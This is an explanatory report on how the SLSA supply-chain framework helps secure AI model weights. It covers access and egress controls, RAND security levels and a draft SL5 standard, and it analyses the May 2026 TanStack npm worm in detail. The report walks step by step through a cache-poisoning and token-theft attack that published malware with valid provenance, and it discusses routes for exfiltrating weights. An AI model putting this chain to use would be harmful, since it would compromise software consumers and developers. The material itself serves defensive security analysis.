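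SLSA can make it harder to steal model weights through a supply chain attack. The programs that train and serve a model have to read its weights, so an attacker who slips malicious code into one of them can make it send the weights out without requesting access to them. Anthropic lists supply chain attacks among six routes to theft that it considered, and its examples include compromised libraries, doctored development tools and attacks on cloud providers. If production machines run only programs with the right provenance, an attacker can't simply install a doctored serving program. But malicious code can still get through if a reviewer approved it or if it comes in a library with genuine provenance.

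SLSA requires two-party review of code at Source L4, which stops one person from changing a program alone. It does not require two-party control of access, which stops one person from reaching the weights alone. A developer needs both, because an engineer with access to the weights can copy them without changing any code, and one without access can still steal them if able to change the serving program alone.

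To get access, an Anthropic employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In its 2023 post, Anthropic called for this pattern in every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.

Anthropic's rules for code are less strict than Source L4. In the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, it requires signed commits, makes named teams responsible for critical parts and requires additional reviews for "some changes". It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor edits to proposals that a reviewer has already approved. Source L4 requires a person to review the final version after such edits, and Anthropic does not say whether a person always does so.

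The control most directly aimed at theft is a limit on outbound traffic, which Anthropic calls egress bandwidth control. A large model's weights take up far more space than its ordinary output, so capping how fast data can leave makes copying them slow and easy to notice. One terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to pass through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second. The cap works even if the attacker has already broken into the machines that hold the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until it became very difficult to steal weights before being detected.

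| Attack | What SLSA offers | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a weight file | Digest and provenance do not match | Two-party control of access |
| Installing a doctored serving program | Provenance is missing or names the wrong source | Allowing only approved programs to run |
| Hiding malicious code in a library | Little, if the library has genuine provenance | Dependency scanning, limits on outbound traffic |
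| Copying weights with a colleague's stolen login | Nothing | Physical security keys, two-party control of access |
| Copying weights with approved access | Nothing | Limits on outbound traffic, monitoring |

ASL-3 only partly covers the last row. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, a category that includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The reason, according to Anthropic's changelog, is that the biological and chemical threats behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one by jailbreaking the public version than through theft.

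A stricter option is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under such conditions to measure the loss in productivity. It also planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future", but had done less work on the physical security those environments would need.

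### RAND's levels and other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and identifies model weight security as a shared element. METR, which evaluates AI models, defines this as measures to keep unauthorised people from accessing the weights. A developer can take such measures with or without SLSA. Google goes further on integrity by checking the provenance of its production software and working on model signing.

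Many discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe which attackers a developer could probably stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states' top-priority operations at SL5. SL3 sounds like ASL-3 and Build L3, but ASL-3 is Anthropic's own set of safeguards, and a Build level describes how someone produced an artifact. A developer could build all its software at Build L3 and still have weights that a moderately skilled thief could steal.

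Anthropic's policy has drawn on RAND's work from the beginning, when the 2023 list of ASL-3 measures that named SLSA used a draft of the RAND report. Anthropic's 2026 policy suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. This recommendation covers both theft and modification of weights. It is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

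*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a US national programme to make SL5 achievable, with protection against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, gives the most detailed account of what SL5 would require. It credits security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

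The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Only signed code that has passed testing may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers, and AI models that conduct research, can run unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the larger network. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and each developer decides which operations are critical. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make training one model across several sites impractical.

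These rules overlap with SLSA where a machine decides whether to run a program, but Thiergart and colleagues require the code to pass tests designed with state attackers in mind, in addition to evidence of its origin. For hardware, they rely on NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161, which covers topics such as counterfeit parts and supplier vetting. They also want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code.

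Signed code can still leak weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to get data out. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Developers might prevent it by running only a small set of programs that they have checked both separately and in combination. If that fails, the cap on outbound data limits the damage, as long as the weights are much larger than the legitimate output that has to leave the enclave.

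## How well does SLSA hold up against real attacks?

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malware as new releases of TanStack, a widely used family of open-source libraries for building web applications. The packages carried valid SLSA provenance that named the right repository and release workflow. This began the largest wave of an attack known as "Mini Shai-Hulud", which reached employees' machines at Mistral AI and OpenAI within two days.

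### The attack on TanStack

TanStack's *Postmortem* counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all uploaded to npm between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. One of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected version. It stole credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then found other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The security firm Wiz attributed the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, which had attacked SAP-related packages in April.

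The attacker did not steal an npm password or change TanStack's code. Instead, the attack combined three weaknesses in the project's automation on GitHub Actions:

1. One workflow measured how proposed changes affected the size of a package. It automatically built code from strangers' proposals, and it ran with the repository's own privileges. The attacker opened a proposal that contained malicious code.
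2. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, so nothing suspicious remained in view.
3. About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the malicious code inside took the short-lived token with which the workflow proves its identity. With that token it could upload packages to npm and have their provenance signed.

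TanStack believes the attack needed all three weaknesses. All three were publicly known, and the attacker reused a published script to exploit the last one. The size-measuring workflow was written to restrict untrusted code to read-only permissions, but GitHub did not apply those permissions to the cache.

The malicious code broke TanStack's tests, which cancelled the normal publishing step, but the malware uploaded the packages itself. Outside researchers raised the alarm about 20 minutes later. TanStack had no alert of its own, and it considers the broken tests lucky because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours. npm's rules also prevented the maintainers from withdrawing most of the packages, so people could keep installing them until npm's staff intervened.

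The worm spread to more than 170 packages, by the SLSA project's count. They included software kits that the French AI developer Mistral AI publishes for using its models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the infection to one developer's device and reports no impact on the company's infrastructure. The infected npm versions did not work because they pointed to a nonexistent file. A Python version did work and stole credentials from Linux machines for about three hours before its removal.

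### What a verifier would have seen

A careful consumer who checked the TanStack packages would have found nothing wrong. The signature was genuine, and the digest matched because the attacker had obtained provenance for the malicious file itself. The builder, repository, workflow and branch were all as expected. A policy like the one for MyPackage, which rejects a build from a fork, would have accepted all of these packages.

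According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), Mistral's Python release bypassed the project's normal release pipeline, and the repository contained no tag, commit or release run for that version. A consumer who required provenance from that pipeline could have rejected the release. Build L2 addresses this kind of attack, but the same worm also used a kind that L2 cannot stop.

### The dispute over the level

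StepSecurity, which TanStack credits with discovering the compromise, announced that the packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) called the malware the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Other reports repeated the Level 3 claim, which made it look as though SLSA's highest build level had failed.

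The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, which does not require isolation between builds. The attack broke three of L3's isolation rules by poisoning another build's cache, reaching the signing identity and influencing a later build. A platform that met those rules would have blocked the cache poisoning.

The project is right about the label. The level depends on the `builder.id`, which in this case named an ordinary GitHub-hosted machine. GitHub rates its platform's attestations at L2 unless the developer takes further steps.

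It is less clear how much protection L3 would have given in practice. The project concedes that the unsafe workflow trigger, which let a stranger's code run with the repository's privileges, falls "entirely outside SLSA's scope". SLSA also doesn't cover whether a workflow's permissions are too broad. An attacker who gets in this way can also steal publishing credentials and upload a package without going through the build. Under L3, such a package would lack valid provenance, but this protects only consumers who check for it.

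The project also concedes that a check on the expected builder would have passed. Requiring L3 would have blocked the malware, but also every genuine TanStack release built the same way, so L3 could have protected TanStack's users only if TanStack had already adopted it.

To reach L3 on GitHub, a project runs its build through a shared workflow that it calls but does not write. According to the SLSA project, this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. That is an improvement if a competent security team maintains the workflow for hundreds of repositories, but anyone who compromises the workflow can then reach all of them. Calling a shared workflow also doesn't guarantee isolation. GitHub's documentation says only that such workflows "can provide" it, and in May 2026 untrusted runs could still write to caches that trusted runs later read. A shared workflow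 that loaded its dependencies from TanStack's poisoned cache would probably have been exposed to the same malware, whatever SLSA level its provenance implied.

A malicious library that the build downloads can alter the package even when the build is perfectly isolated, and the build platform will still sign an accurate record of the result. The SLSA project accepts that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can produce provenance that meets the consumer's policy.

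So L3 would have broken this particular attack chain, but Kurmi's broader warning applies at every level: provenance identifies the pipeline that made a package, but it cannot show that the pipeline was doing what its owners wanted. The SLSA project comes close to the same conclusion in its own analysis.

### The effect on OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. From there the attackers got into some of the internal source code repositories those employees could access and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm.

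The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Someone with these certificates could make a fake app look like a genuine OpenAI product. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates, but it replaced them and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It also worked with platform providers to block new apps that used the old certificates.

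OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, altered its software, or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. Its statement does not discuss model weights separately. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company had reason to be careful because the certificate change forced it to tell every Mac user about the incident.

After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to deploy software that validates the provenance of new packages, along with a setting called `minimumReleaseAge`, which blocks versions published too recently. The rollout was in phases and had not yet reached the two devices. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. Only the waiting period would have blocked it, because the TanStack packages had valid provenance.

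Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a similar experience. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### Defences on top of SLSA

The SLSA project recommends several further controls, which vary in how much they would have helped in May.

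A consumer can require source attestations as well as build provenance. The Source track's records show whether a revision went through the required review, so they would expose an attacker who took over a maintainer's account and pushed malicious code. The records would not have caught the TanStack packages, because the malicious code was never merged and the releases ran from revisions that maintainers had merged in the normal way.

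Independent rebuilding would have worked much better. A rebuilder takes the same source, builds it on separate infrastructure and publishes its own copy. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected that copy, so anyone who installed it would have been safe. Where a build is reproducible, the rebuilder can also compare its output with the original. The difference here was obvious, since one malicious package took up 905 KB, compared with 190 KB for a clean version, and contained a large file that the project's settings should have excluded. But somebody has to pay for the second build and consumers have to wait for it, and rebuilding is rarely practical for large AI models.

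An alert for packages published by failed runs would have taken little effort to set up. Both release runs that published malware ended in failure, and a failed run should not publish anything. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded. The project says an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, which seems optimistic given that researchers noticed the packages in about 20 minutes. Still, the first run failed more than five minutes before the second batch of packages appeared, so automatically blocking further publishing might have halved the number of malicious versions. Malware that didn't break the tests would not have triggered the alert.

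OpenAI's measure, a waiting period, needs no cooperation from the package's producer. A team that refused versions less than 24 hours old would not have installed the TanStack malware, because researchers identified it well within that time. The npm client has offered such a setting since February 2026, but the blogger Robert notes that it is off by default. pnpm, a rival tool for installing the same packages, has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. The method relies on somebody examining new releases during the wait, and it fails against malware that stays hidden for longer. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the team exempts them.

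Few organisations can run every check on every dependency. The SLSA project proposes that a trusted verifier examine all the attestations for a package and publish one signed summary, which consumers can check instead. This saves consumers work but adds another party they have to trust.

### Repairs at GitHub and npm

TanStack restructured the unsafe workflow and cleared its caches on the day of the attack. GitHub, which owns npm, then changed its defaults so other projects would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

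On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) updated its standard tool for fetching code so that it no longer fetches outsiders' proposed changes into workflows with the repository's privileges. Developers can still fetch such code with other commands, the update doesn't cover some other triggers, and projects can opt out. On 26 June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, which closes the path from the size-measuring workflow to the release. This gives every project on GitHub part of the isolation that L3 requires, whether or not it uses SLSA.

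Version 12 of the npm client, released in July, protects people who install packages. Unless the user allows it, the client no longer runs a dependency's install scripts or fetches dependencies directly from code repositories (The Hacker News, 2026). The TanStack malware relied on both. However, blocking install scripts does not stop malware that runs when a program loads the infected library, as the malware in Mistral's Python release did.

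Attackers kept publishing malware with valid provenance after these repairs. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another case from a separate campaign.

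### Why developers have found SLSA hard to adopt

TanStack's provenance was at L2, and L3 takes more work. The best available evidence on what makes SLSA difficult is a few years old. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,523 discussions of SLSA from the issue trackers of 233 GitHub repositories, dating from June 2021 to September 2023. A topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, sorted the discussions into nine groups. Two researchers then read and coded 179 discussions by hand, about 20 from each group.

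| Difficulty | Discussions | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | Tools that generate provenance are laborious to set up and sometimes fail silently |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Terms such as "hermetic" and "hosted" lack clear definitions |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | Attestations have no standard home, and small projects have no second reviewer |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Developers cannot tell which attacks SLSA is meant to stop |

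The counts measure what people discussed, which may not be what held them back most. The two-person review requirement came up in only 19 discussions, yet it may be the hardest to meet, because many open-source projects have a single maintainer and better tools can't change that. One suggestion in the discussions was for lone maintainers to review each other's projects.

Developers also asked for simpler ways to generate provenance, better verification tools, and documentation with examples of what SLSA does not cover. npm's built-in provenance now spares JavaScript projects much of the setup. Most of the study period also predates SLSA 1.0, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

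Tamanna and colleagues drew their sample from the SLSA project's own repositories and from projects that already used its tools, so the sample leaves out developers who looked at SLSA and decided not to adopt it.
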